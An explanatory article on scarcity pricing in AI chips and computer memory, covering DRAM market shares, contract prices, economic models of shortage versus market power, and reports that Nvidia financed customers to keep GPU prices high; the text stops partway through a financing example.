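# Scarcity pricing in AI chips and memory, and its effect on consumer electronics prices

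## The chips, the companies that make them, and the price rises

Scarcity pricing happens when makers cannot quickly produce more of something and buyers bid against each other for the available supply. Computer memory has been priced this way since 2025. Companies building AI data centers want more memory than factories can produce, which has raised the price for other buyers, including the makers of phones, laptops and game consoles. AI chips, the processors that do the computing in those data centers, have been scarce for longer, and one American company, Nvidia, sells most of them. People still dispute how much of the price rise comes from a real shortage, how much from Nvidia's market power and how much from an alleged agreement among the memory makers.

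Large buyers paid $8.70 for a standard 16-gigabit memory chip in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory needs eight of those chips, so their total price rose from about $70 to about $384.

### The chips

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are usually 30 centimeters across. A factory prints hundreds of chips on each wafer and then cuts them apart, and the industry measures factory capacity in wafers per month. According to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, or roughly 40% of world output. That puts world output at a little over two million memory wafers a month.

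A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a processor that does many simple calculations at the same time. Designers first built GPUs to draw video-game images, but training and running AI models takes the same kind of arithmetic. Gaming cards and data centers now use the same basic design, though the data-center versions are much larger and more expensive. The term "AI chip" covers the data-center versions and similar processors from other companies.

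A processor needs memory to work. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), listed as "RAM" on a laptop's specification sheet, is the fast memory that holds whatever a device is working on. It loses its contents when the power goes off. Its types include DDR for desktop computers and servers, LPDDR for phones and thin laptops, and GDDR for graphics cards.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM. Makers stack DRAM chips and connect them, and the stack sits right beside an AI chip so that data can move in and out much faster. HBM has a large effect on phone prices because it is made from the same sort of wafer, in the same factories, as the memory in phones, and a gigabyte of it uses more wafer than a gigabyte of any other DRAM. All the other types are together called ordinary DRAM.

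Unlike DRAM, NAND flash keeps data when the power is off, and it provides the storage in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs). It is made differently from DRAM, so a maker cannot simply switch a production line from one to the other.

| Device | Processor | Working memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | AI chips, plus general-purpose processors (CPUs) | HBM beside the AI chips, ordinary DRAM beside the CPUs | SSDs |
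| Gaming card | One GPU | GDDR | None |
| Laptop | CPU, sometimes a GPU as well | DDR or LPDDR | SSD |
| Phone | One chip that combines CPU and GPU | LPDDR | NAND flash |

AI servers use ordinary DRAM as well as HBM. In Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, each CPU socket comes with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures from the research firm Counterpoint. Revenue from HBM nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because revenue from ordinary DRAM grew faster. So data centers compete with laptop and phone makers for both factory space and some of the same products.

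### Who makes what

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes its processors and, in a later step called packaging, mounts high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the memory makers beside them. The finished products go mostly to the big cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta) and to AI developers. Nvidia is by far the largest seller of both AI chips and gaming GPUs, but it competes for TSMC's manufacturing capacity with its closest rival, AMD, which also has no factories, and with Google and Amazon, which design AI chips for their own data centers.

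The memory makers manufacture their own chips. Samsung and SK Hynix are South Korean, and Micron is American. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes SK Hynix as Nvidia's main supplier, while Samsung sells to both Nvidia and AMD.

These three companies took over 90% of DRAM revenue until about a year ago, and their share has slowly fallen since, according to quarterly counts by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. People often write that they hold over 90% of the market, and CSIS gives them "more than 90 percent" of production in one article and 95% of supply in the other. The figures below are TrendForce's, as reprinted in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025), *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

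| Share of DRAM revenue | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 32.6% | 38.5% | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | 33.2% | 28.8% | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| Micron | 25.7% | 22.4% | 23.3% | 20.6% |
| The three together | 91.5% | 89.7% | 87.6% | 87.1% |
| World DRAM revenue | $41.4 billion | $97 billion | $154.7 billion | $192.6 billion |

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 are nearly the same, at 38%, 29% and 21%, or 88% together. Most of the rest has gone to CXMT, a Chinese maker whose share of revenue rose from 7.6% in the first quarter of 2026 to 9.5% in the second, according to TrendForce. Counterpoint puts its share at 9% in the third.

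The three companies still dominate the DRAM market. Their combined quarterly DRAM revenue rose from about $38 billion to about $168 billion in one year. Buyers who want a large volume of DRAM, and cannot or will not buy from Chinese manufacturers, still have to buy from one of the three.

NAND flash is less concentrated. *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) puts Samsung's share of revenue for the quarter at 28%, SK Hynix's at 19%, the Japanese company Kioxia's at 15% and China's YMTC's at 13%, with Micron and SanDisk also in the top six. YMTC's share of storage capacity shipped was higher, at 16%, because it sells little to data centers, which pay higher prices. Revenue shares in both NAND and DRAM depend on what a company sells as well as how much.

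CSIS reports projections that data centers will consume roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, though its other article gives a range of 50% to 70%. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND flash make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. If that is even roughly right, memory now accounts for a large part of the cost of an AI data center, and a good part of the total goes to companies other than Nvidia.

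### Contract prices and spot prices

Most memory sells at a contract price. A large buyer, such as a computer maker, negotiates with a memory maker what it will pay for the coming month or quarter. Research firms collect these prices and publish averages, which are the source of most headlines about memory.

The spot price is the open-market price of chips available now. Much less memory is sold this way than under contract, mostly through traders and to smaller firms. Spot prices can change within days. When they are well above contract prices, memory makers have a strong argument for raising the price in the next contract.

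*10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, describes how some DRAM makers sought price increases of 15% to 20% in talks for the fourth quarter of 2026, customers resisted, and large orders stalled. The average contract price of the benchmark, an older 8-gigabit chip common in PCs, still rose from $26 in September to a record $27.50 in October. It was $2.90 when tracking began in 2016.

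Large customers are increasingly signing long-term agreements, which reserve memory output for one buyer, often for three to five years, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. Many of these contracts include a maximum price. TrendForce estimates that such ceilings now cover nearly half of the volume that buyers purchase, Evertiq reports. Two companies can therefore pay quite different prices for the same chip in the same month, depending on whether one of them signed early.

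### From glut to shortage

The shortage followed a glut. In 2022 and 2023 people bought fewer phones and computers than the memory makers had planned for, prices collapsed, and the makers lost money and cut production. According to CSIS, sales of all memory then recovered by nearly 79% in 2024, from about $92 billion to $165 billion.

The recovery in DRAM looked normal until the market changed sharply in the autumn of 2025. DRAM revenue was $26 billion in the third quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry's Revenue Rose by 13.6% QoQ for 3Q24* (2024). A copy of the release on TechPowerUp shows that the firm then expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to fall. In late November 2025, TrendForce (2025) forecast that those prices would rise 45% to 50% in a single quarter.

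DRAM revenue rose by about 80% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Counterpoint figure cited in TelecomLive's *Global DRAM revenue surges 80% sequentially in 1Q26, nears $100 bn milestone*, and by 59.5% in the second, according to TrendForce. By June, American trade associations for carmakers, retailers, telecoms companies and others were asking the Trump administration to intervene. In August an AFP reporter found a computer shop in Hong Kong that had pinned up news articles about the shortage next to its price list for customers who wanted an explanation. The same story, Asharq Al-Awsat's *AI Keeps Consumer Prices High in 'RAMaggedon' Chip Crunch* (2026), reports that Samsung's finance chief expects the shortage to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028.

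Price increases have slowed since the summer. DRAM revenue grew 24.5% in the third quarter, and TrendForce expects contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise another 10% to 15% in the fourth. It attributes the slowdown to price ceilings in long-term agreements and to PC and phone makers hardly being able to absorb further increases.

The direction of NAND flash prices is less clear. At the start of October, TrendForce forecast a rise of 15% to 20% for the quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). A month later, Han (2026) reported in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* that suppliers were saying prices could not go any higher. One NAND benchmark stopped rising in October after 21 months of increases, but it tracks an older kind of flash used in memory cards and USB sticks, so it is weak evidence about server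 drive prices. As of early December 2026, DRAM prices are at a record and still climbing, while NAND prices may have peaked.

Little of this growth came from selling more memory. In the third quarter, when DRAM revenue rose by about a quarter, shipments measured in bits rose by about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures that TechRadar cites. This could happen because factories were already running at full capacity or because companies were holding back production.

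### Four ways to control supply

People who accuse a chip company of "controlling supply" can mean at least four different things. Suppose a memory maker can process 100,000 wafers a month.

- **Withholding.** It processes only 80,000, or stores finished chips in a warehouse, in order to push up the price.
- **Allocation.** It processes all 100,000 but moves 20,000 of them from laptop memory to HBM, because HBM or some other server product pays better.
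- **Building slowly.** It runs at full capacity and decides against a new factory that would have added 50,000 wafers a month a few years later.
- **Supporting demand.** It leaves output alone and invests in its customers, lends to them or guarantees their debts, so that they can buy more at the same price.

A laptop maker cannot tell withholding from allocation by looking at its own deliveries, because 20,000 wafers' worth of laptop memory is missing either way. Withholding leads to idle production lines and growing stocks, while allocation leads to rising output of something else.

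There is plenty of evidence that memory makers are allocating production to some products over others, and CSIS notes that all three acknowledge favoring HBM. Micron has been shifting toward server memory, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*, and the agency report on October's prices cites a forecast that South Korean makers will produce at least 20% less PC memory in 2027 than in 2026. Evidence that the companies were leaving production lines idle would be much more serious.

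Slow factory construction is the hardest behavior to judge, because a company would build slowly whether it was being cautious or trying to keep chips scarce. A memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to bring into operation, according to CSIS, and memory makers have reason to be cautious after their heavy losses in 2023.

People suspect both Nvidia and the memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of keeping chips scarce, but the companies control different things. Nvidia has no production lines of its own to leave idle. It decides how many chips to order from TSMC, how to divide them between data centers and gamers, which customers to supply first and what to charge, and it has the cash to help its customers pay. The memory makers decide how many wafers to run, which kind of memory to make on them and when to build the next factory. They don't set GPU prices,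 but they affect what GPUs cost to make. Plaintiffs have accused the memory makers in court of agreeing to restrict supply, but proof of that would not show that Nvidia kept AI chips scarce. Likewise, evidence that Nvidia props up demand for its chips would not show that the memory makers ever left a production line idle.

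## How a shortage sets prices, with and without a dominant seller

When a factory can't make any more chips, the price depends on how much buyers are willing to pay. If more buyers turn up, the price rises until enough of them drop out, even though each chip costs no more to make. A seller that could make more chips but chooses not to can also get a price far above cost. Buyers see the same high price in both cases, and much of the dispute over memory and AI chips is about whether prices are high because sellers can't make more or because they choose not to.

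### Scarcity rent

A scarcity rent is the part of a price above unit cost that arises because capacity is full and buyers compete for it. *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* (2003), an article by the economist Timothy Brennan in the magazine Regulation, illustrates this with seaside hotels. A room costs $50 a day to clean and maintain, and the building costs $30 per room per day, averaged over the year. If guests come all year, competing hotels charge $80. If the town fills up for only three months each summer, the winter price falls to $50, so the hotels have to earn the whole year's building cost in the summer, and the summer price is $170.

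Anyone can build a hotel in this town, and no hotel can influence the going rate. The gap between $170 and $50 therefore doesn't come from a cartel, though an investigator might suspect one. If a regulator capped the price at $50, nobody would build a hotel.

Memory factories have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Who Are You Calling Irrational?*, a discussion paper from the US Justice Department's antitrust division, Pittman (2009) argues that the true cost of one more unit includes a yearly charge for the equipment that makes it, which covers both wear and the return that investors require. At illustrative rates of 10% a year for investors' return and 20% for the equipment's loss of value, a $15 billion memory factory has to earn $4.5 billion a year above its running costs to break even. A high margin over running costs is therefore normal in this industry. *Understanding Competitive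 Pricing and Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets* calls it a myth that companies with large fixed costs need market power to stay profitable.

Scarcity rent can also far exceed the cost of the factory. New capacity takes years to build, and until it opens the price can rise as high as buyers will pay. Brennan's Regulation article argues that such rents do not imply anticompetitive conduct. They last only as long as the limit on output matters. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and scarcity, shows that a fixed stock of computing equipment need not earn a permanent rent, because the rent depends on users running into a limit on how much work the equipment can do.

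### The markup rule

Market power is the ability to raise a price by selling less. Take a monopolist, a single seller with no rivals, that can make as many units as it likes. One more sale brings in the price of that unit, but to find the extra buyer the seller has to lower its price a little for everybody. It keeps expanding until the extra income, after that loss, equals the cost of the extra unit. Georgiadis, in *Module 1*, of his lecture notes on pricing, derives the result:

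(P − c) / P = 1 / ε

P is the price, and c, the avoidable unit cost, is what the seller saves by not making the last unit. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The markup is a quarter of the price if ε is 4 and half the price if ε is 2, so buyers who can't easily do without the product pay more.

With n equal rivals, each choosing how much to make, the markup shrinks to 1 / (nε). A rival that expands lowers the price for everyone but bears only its own share of the loss, so it expands further than a monopolist would. When the rivals differ in size, each firm's markup equals its market share divided by the elasticity, according to the textbook chapter *Cournot Oligopoly*.

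That gives a rough idea of DRAM makers' markups. If a 1% price rise cut DRAM sales by 0.5%, Samsung, with about 38% of the market, would have a markup of 76% of its price, and Micron, with about 21%, a markup of 42%. Neither would need a shortage or an agreement with other firms. The 0.5% figure is a guess, and the formula assumes that every firm sells the same product, which isn't true of DRAM. Still, three large companies acting independently could have very high margins.

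The result is different if firms compete by undercutting each other's prices and each could supply the whole market. Georgiadis shows that two firms are then enough to push the price down to cost, because the higher-priced one sells nothing. Limited capacity prevents this, because a firm already selling all it can make gains nothing by undercutting, and a firm that raises its price can still sell to the customers its rival turns away.

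### A worked example

Suppose buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q, and each unit costs 20 to make. With unlimited capacity, competing firms raise output until the price falls to 20 and they sell 80 units.

One more sale adds 100 − 2Q to a monopolist's income. This equals the unit cost of 20 when Q is 40, so the monopolist sells 40 units at a price of 60. The markup is two-thirds of the price and the elasticity at that point is 1.5, as the rule requires. With three equal rivals, the lower price needed to sell one more unit reduces a seller's income only on its own sales, q, so each expands until 100 − Q − q equals 20. Each then sells 20 units, so total sales are 60 and the price is 40.

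| Total capacity | Many competing firms | Three equal rivals | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Price 20, 80 sold | Price 40, 60 sold | Price 60, 40 sold |
| 60 units | Price 40, 60 sold | Price 40, 60 sold | Price 60, 40 sold, 20 unsold |
| 30 units | Price 70, 30 sold | Price 70, 30 sold | Price 70, 30 sold |

With a capacity of 30, the price is 70 whoever owns the factories. The monopolist would like to sell 40 units, so it has no reason to hold back any of the 30 it can make. The scarcity rent is 50 per unit. Because the price is the same either way, buyers can't tell from it how much competition there is.

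The profit margin doesn't distinguish monopoly pricing from a shortage either. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI hardware, puts the gross margin of Nvidia, the dominant GPU seller, at nearly 75% in 2024. A monopolist would choose that margin if the elasticity of demand were about 1.33. But in the example, when capacity is 30, every kind of seller earns a 71% margin, including firms with no market power. So Nvidia's margin is consistent with both monopoly pricing and a severe shortage.

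With a capacity of 60, a monopolist charges more than three rivals would. If it sold all 60 units, it would get 40 for each and earn 1,200 above its costs. By leaving 20 unsold, it gets 60 for each of the other 40 and earns 1,600. The people who would have paid between 40 and 60 go without a product that costs 20 to make. If three rivals share the capacity equally, none of them has this incentive. A rival that cuts its sales from 20 units to 19 raises the price to 41, but its own profit falls from 400 to 399 while the other two gain. The three could get the monopoly result only by acting together, with none of them selling more than agreed.

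Now suppose demand grows, as it has for memory, so that buyers will take Q units at a price of 160 − Q. A monopolist would like to sell 70 units but has capacity for only 60, so it brings its 20 idle units of capacity back into use and sells all 60 at a price of 100. Competing firms would charge the same price. A seller that supports demand, for instance by financing its customers, also raises the price without changing its output.

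Strong demand makes sellers less likely to withhold supply. Full factories and buyers willing to pay more would also explain why DRAM revenue has lately grown much faster than shipments. Idle capacity is more likely in a slump, but it is then harder to tell whether it is a sign of market power. The memory makers cut production in the glut of 2022 and 2023, but firms without market power would have done the same once the price fell below their avoidable cost.

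### Building too little

A company with market power can also keep the price up by not building capacity. With the original demand and a capacity of 30, the price is 70, which is 50 above the unit cost. If new capacity costs 30 per unit produced over its life, a competing firm that ignores its effect on the price will build, because it expects to sell the extra unit for 70. Such firms keep building until capacity reaches 50 and the price falls to 50.

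Three equal rivals stop building earlier, at a capacity of 37.5 and a price of 62.5. A monopolist gains only 20 from an extra unit, because it lowers the price of all the others, so the monopolist builds nothing and the price stays at 70. Every factory is full in all of these cases. In a long boom, then, market power is more likely to limit investment in new capacity than to leave existing factories idle.

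Caution can also stop competing firms from building. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the boom ends and the price falls back to 20. The expected gain from an extra unit is then 25, less than the 30 it costs, so they build nothing either. To tell them apart from the monopolist, an investigator would need to know what they expected when they decided, for example from internal forecasts or board papers.

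### Looking for withheld output

Economists have the most practice at separating the effects of shortage from those of market power in electricity markets, where prices jump when plants reach capacity on hot afternoons. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) estimates what electricity would have cost if every company had sold power whenever the price exceeded its cost of production. As supply tightened, spending in the wholesale market rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The paper attributes 21% of the increase to higher production costs, 20% to rents that competitive sellers would also have earned, and 59% to market power.

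Brennan distrusts comparisons of prices with estimated costs. If the estimate includes only running costs, the ordinary recovery of building costs at peak times can look like market power. Uncertainty about demand and breakdowns can produce similar patterns. Borenstein and colleagues say they chose their assumptions to understate market power. They also found long periods when prices were close to their estimate of cost, which is hard to explain if the method always finds market power. They cite separate evidence that large firms in California withheld output.

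Brennan proposes looking at quantities. An investigator would identify plants that could have run profitably at the going price but didn't, then check whether maintenance or startup costs explain why. When one firm withholds output, all producers benefit from the higher price, but a large firm benefits most because it sells more units. If shutdowns are strategic, large producers should have more than their share of them.

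For memory, that means idle production lines or growing inventories at a time when chips sell for far more than they cost to make. If Samsung cut its output by a larger percentage than Micron did, that would be more suspicious than equal percentage cuts.

The test is harder to apply to chips than to electricity. Borenstein and colleagues had the hourly output and detailed costs of individual power plants, thanks to a history of regulation, and memory makers publish nothing like that. Chips, unlike electricity, can also be kept in a warehouse. A growing stock might mean that a company is holding chips back, but the chips might also be waiting for a customer to collect them, or the company might expect a higher price next quarter. One quarter of rising stocks would therefore prove little, but several in a row, with prices at a record and customers asking for more, would be hard to explain unless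 the company was holding chips back.

### Why a seller might charge less than buyers would pay

Every price in the example so far has matched demand to supply. Real chip sellers often charge less than that and ration instead. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on second-hand GPUs, organizations waited more than 6 to 12 months for new hardware during recent shortages, and some could not get an allocation. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of Nvidia's H100 AI chip rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage. It adds that speculators hoarded the chips, but it cites work from 2014, which can't be evidence about 2023.

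In the example with 30 units, suppose the seller charges 50 instead of 70. Fifty buyers now want a unit, 20 of them leave with nothing, and the seller gives up 600. Loertscher and Muir (2022), in *Monopoly Pricing, Optimal Randomization, and Resale*, found that deliberate rationing pays only if revenue is "nonconcave", meaning roughly that income does not follow a single smooth hump as sales increase. The example's straight-line demand does produce a single hump, so the seller loses money by rationing in a one-off sale and would need some other reason to do it.

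Sellers may run out of stock simply because they don't change their prices every day, and costs or demand can move in the meantime. Holden (2025) argues from retail scanner data that rationing is common for this reason. He estimates that in the short run the cost of an extra unit rises a bit faster than output, so a shop or factory with a 10% markup loses money on extra sales once it expands by about 8%. It then does better to run out than to serve everyone at the old price. This explanation doesn't require sellers to act strategically. It fits products with a published list price, such as graphics cards, better than memory contracts, which sellers renegotiate every month or quarter.

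Suppliers may also favor regular customers. *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991) describes industries where suppliers refuse new customers and put established ones on quotas, and argues that competition can lead to price differences between customers. So if one laptop maker pays more than another for the same memory, or can't get any, that alone is not a sign of market power.

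Gilbert and Klemperer (2000), in *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing*, give a strategic reason for a seller to ration instead of raising its price. In their model, customers must spend money they can't get back before they can use the product. For example, a customer might value a unit at 60 and have to spend 5 in advance to redesign its own product around it. If the price is 70 in a shortage, the customer gets nothing and the 5 is wasted. If the seller charges 50 and picks 30 of the 50 applicants at random, the customer has a 60% chance of gaining 10. That is worth 6 on average, more than the 5 it spends, so it goes ahead. The seller loses income in the shortage but gains a customer for quieter times. In an earlier version, Gilbert and Klemperer find that a single price, with rationing when demand is high, can earn more than prices that always clear the market.

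The theory requires a real up-front investment by buyers and a seller they can trust to keep its price down. It fits Nvidia quite well. Nvidia's customers write software for its chips, and *Photons = Tokens* argues that much of the value lies in the software that makes a chip programmable. A startup might hesitate to commit if it expected Nvidia to charge whatever the market would bear in every shortage. The theory fits ordinary memory less well. Device makers have to design their products around a type of memory, but Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make much the same types, so the investment doesn't tie device makers to one supplier. The memory makers also haven't kept prices down.

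*Buying Frenzies and Seller-Induced Excess Demand* (DeGraba, 1995) considers customers who don't yet know how much they will like a product. Suppose a new gadget costs 20 to make and will be worth 80 to five customers and 40 to another five, but none of them knows which group they are in. If they wait and find out, the seller's best option is to charge 80 and sell five, for a profit of 300. Before they find out, each would pay up to the average, 60. They would rather wait, but if the seller makes only nine units, anyone who waits finds none left. They all rush to buy at 60, and the seller makes a profit of 360.

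This works only if the seller doesn't make more gadgets later. Courty and Nasiry (2013), in *Product Launches and Buying Frenzies*, point out that most manufacturers do, and that evidence from the car market contradicts DeGraba's version. In their own model, which has two periods of production, a launch shortage can still be profitable if customers are moderately impatient and unsure enough of what they want. They cite the shortage of Nintendo's Wii console from 2006 to 2009, and take repeated launch shortages as a sign of deliberate strategy. This evidence is weak, because a factory may start slowly every time it makes a new product. Their model also lets the seller produce as much as it likes, which a chip company in 2026 can't do. The idea might apply to a new gaming card, but it fits memory chips less well, because a laptop maker knows what a 16-gigabit chip is worth to it.

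Competition limits these strategies too. *Strategic Capacity Rationing to Induce Early Purchases* (Liu and van Ryzin, 2008) finds that firms can no longer get customers to buy early by creating a risk of shortage once there are too many competitors, because customers who miss out can buy elsewhere.

### Products that last

An AI chip works for years, which can make it hard for a dominant seller to keep its price high. *Durability and Monopoly* (Coase, 1972) gives the classic account of this problem. In the example, a monopolist sells 40 units at 60. The remaining customers would all pay less than 60, so it can make more money by cutting the price to 40 and selling 20 more. It would then cut the price to 30, then 25, and keep going down towards the cost of 20. Customers who expect these cuts won't pay 60 in the first place. Coase conjectured that if the seller can cut its price quickly enough,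 it has to start close to cost.

This seems to apply to AI chips, at least on paper, because buyers have good reason to expect a better deal later. *Photons = Tokens* dates Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell, Vera Rubin and Feynman generations to 2022, 2024, 2026 and 2028, and estimates that each does about five times as much work as the last when running AI models. Old chips also lose value quickly. *DumpsterCluster* reports that the second-hand price of the V100, a much older Nvidia chip, fell from about $215 to between $50 and $60 in two years.

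Customers buy anyway, because they would lose more by waiting than they would save from the lower price. A customer who values a chip at 70 gains 10 by paying 60 now and 30 by paying 40 later, so it buys now only if it would lose more than two-thirds of the later gain by waiting. That is a lot for a household choosing a graphics card, but an AI company racing its competitors might well lose that much. *Photons = Tokens* makes the same argument to explain why Nvidia's margins had held up.

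Rationing could also help with the problem. *Rationing in a Durable Goods Monopoly* (Denicolò and Garella, 1999) considers a seller that can't commit to future prices. Suppose it charges 50 in the example. If it serves all 50 customers who want a unit, its best next price is 35. If it serves only 40 of them, chosen by lottery, ten customers willing to pay 50 are still waiting, and its best next price is 40. Customers who expect 40 rather than 35 have less reason to wait. The seller gives up some sales today but may get a better price both now and later.

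The lottery is essential here because if the keenest customers get their chips first, no keen buyers are left to keep the later price high. Shops that sell gaming cards to whoever arrives first come fairly close to running a lottery. AI chip sellers instead give priority to the largest cloud companies, as *DumpsterCluster* notes, and those are probably among the keenest buyers. *Buying frenzies in durable-goods markets* offers a related theory that a monopolist may limit sales to protect its product's resale value, since buyers pay more for something they can resell at a good price. This theory looks weak for AI chips because new generations would reduce the value of old ones however few Nvidia had sold.

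A limit on capacity solves the seller's problem more directly. Coase's argument assumes the seller can flood the market almost instantly. Kahn's *The Durable Goods Monopolist and Consistency with Increasing Costs* (1986) showed that the full result holds only if extra units always cost the same to make. When faster production costs more, the monopolist sells more slowly. McAfee and Wiseman's *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture* (2008) proved that if capacity costs anything at all, the seller can earn at least 29.8% of the ordinary monopoly profit, even if it can add capacity whenever it likes. In the example, that is about 480 out of 1,600. Customers can see that building a huge factory for a short burst of cheap sales would never be profitable, so they don't wait for those sales.

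Boyce, Church and Vojtassak (2012) show in a two-period model that a capacity limit can raise the profit of a dominant seller of durable goods, because customers who expect little supply next year also expect high prices. Nvidia depends on TSMC's factories, and its customers know that it can't double its output in a few months, so they have less reason to wait for a price cut. This would also give Nvidia a reason not to seek every wafer TSMC could offer, though that doesn't show Nvidia has held back. Memory makers have less need of such a limit, because most of their large customers build new phones, laptops and servers every month and need new chips for each one.

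## Nvidia's AI chip prices and the reports that it kept them high

Nvidia publishes no list prices for its AI chips. Large customers negotiate prices, usually for whole racks of dozens of GPUs, plus CPUs and networking equipment, and two customers can pay different prices for the same rack. Nvidia also chooses which customers to supply first. These are usually the largest cloud companies, but in recent years Nvidia has invested in smaller ones that buy its chips. In November 2026 this led to reports that it had deliberately kept its prices high.

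### What the profit margin shows

Nvidia's AI chip prices are private, so the best public guide to them is the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products. For the quarter ended October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and a gross margin of 74.8%. On average, a product that cost $25 to make sold for about $100. Data-center products brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue, so the margin mostly reflects sales of AI chips and the equipment around them.

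Nvidia has no chip factories. Its operating expenses, which include chip design, came to $9.2 billion in the quarter, leaving an operating profit of $77.5 billion, two-thirds of revenue. Fixed costs therefore account for little of the margin, and most of it must be scarcity rent, market power or both.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs prompted Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year ending in January 2028. This is a small clue about the mix, because a seller that reprices when its costs rise probably has some room to choose its price. In the earlier example with only 30 units to sell, the buyers' bids set the price at 70 whether a unit costs 20 or 40 to make. A monopolist with spare capacity would respond to the same cost increase by raising its price from 60 to 70. The evidence is weak,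 though, because competing firms with spare capacity also pass on costs, and because a seller that wanted to raise prices anyway can cite rising costs as a reason customers will accept.

### What the Wall Street Journal reported

The Wall Street Journal published two reports in the days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November 2026. The first profiled Colette Kress, the finance chief, who became interim chief executive. The second, on November 15, covered Nvidia's financing of other companies. Other outlets have summarized both.

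According to *‘I don’t even need you guys’* (Dina, 2026), a summary of the second report, Nvidia announced a financing program in July, and about a month later Huang and Kress began to question the return on some of the deals. Huang told his finance team that the big cloud companies planned to use other chips, which left Nvidia committed to buying more wafers and memory than it needed. TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims*, which summarizes the profile of Kress, quotes the word "avalanche" to describe the semiconductors Nvidia had ordered from TSMC.

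The financing went largely to "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that buy AI chips and rent them out by the hour. Nvidia invested in some companies and gave others guarantees, also called backstops, which are promises to pay if the customer can't. Kress worried about the scale of these deals, but Nvidia pushed ahead. During the summer Huang berated her, calling her "a deer in headlights", according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by the Journal.

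Huang then asked his staff to find a way to judge whether the guarantees were worth it, and by the end of August Nvidia had paused some deals in progress. It also reduced its commitment to a data-center lease that OpenAI had signed in Piketon, Ohio, after Kress became skeptical of it. This is probably the deal that, according to TechSpot, originally included a $250 billion backstop for the world's largest data center.

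At an Nvidia conference in Berlin in October, Huang told customers about a Japanese soup vendor who refused him a second serving after he had waited in a long line, because there wasn't enough soup for everyone. He also told the heads of neoclouds to make their own customers pay upfront, and complained that they weren't charging enough. "I could just give all this capacity to Elon!" he said, meaning Elon Musk, according to two executives who heard him and one who was briefed on the remarks.

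That last remark shows how much power Nvidia has over who gets its chips, since its chief executive could threaten a roomful of companies with losing their supply. It also fits poorly with the surplus, because if Musk really would have taken all the chips in October, Nvidia no longer had too many. Huang may have found buyers in the meantime, or he may have been bluffing.

### What other outlets inferred

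TechSpot's headline says Nvidia "deliberately" kept prices high, and the article gives high prices as the reason for the deals. According to the article, the soup story praises a diverse customer base and high prices, and suggests that the financing raised prices by making demand look stronger than it was. In the Futurism article *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, Tangermann (2026) describes the same profile differently, saying Nvidia hoped to win loyal new customers who would absorb the extra stock. He presents the price theory as speculation, writing that Nvidia "may have" used "artificial scarcity" to create the illusion of a chip shortage.

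The soup story doesn't support the claim of artificial scarcity. The vendor allocates his soup by limiting each customer to one bowl, but he sells all of it. He would be withholding soup only if he kept some back from sale.

If Huang learned of the surplus in the spring and launched the July program in response, he used financing to avoid cutting prices or writing off wafers. If he learned of it in August, the program came first and the surplus helped to end it. TechSpot reports that Nvidia pushed for more deals because of the surplus, while Dina's summary mentions the surplus as part of the retreat. Both accounts could be true of different deals. Dated internal emails or board papers would settle the order of events.

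The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* supports the more modest claim that Nvidia was using its money to support demand well before anyone reported a surplus. It reports that Nvidia became one of the most active backers of AI startups and small cloud providers over three years, largely because Huang wanted to ensure strong demand for its chips.

### How financing customers can raise a price

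In the earlier example, buyers will take Q units at a price of 100 − Q. Here the seller has 60 units and has already paid for them. Leaving any unsold would save nothing, so the seller ignores their cost and tries to maximize revenue.

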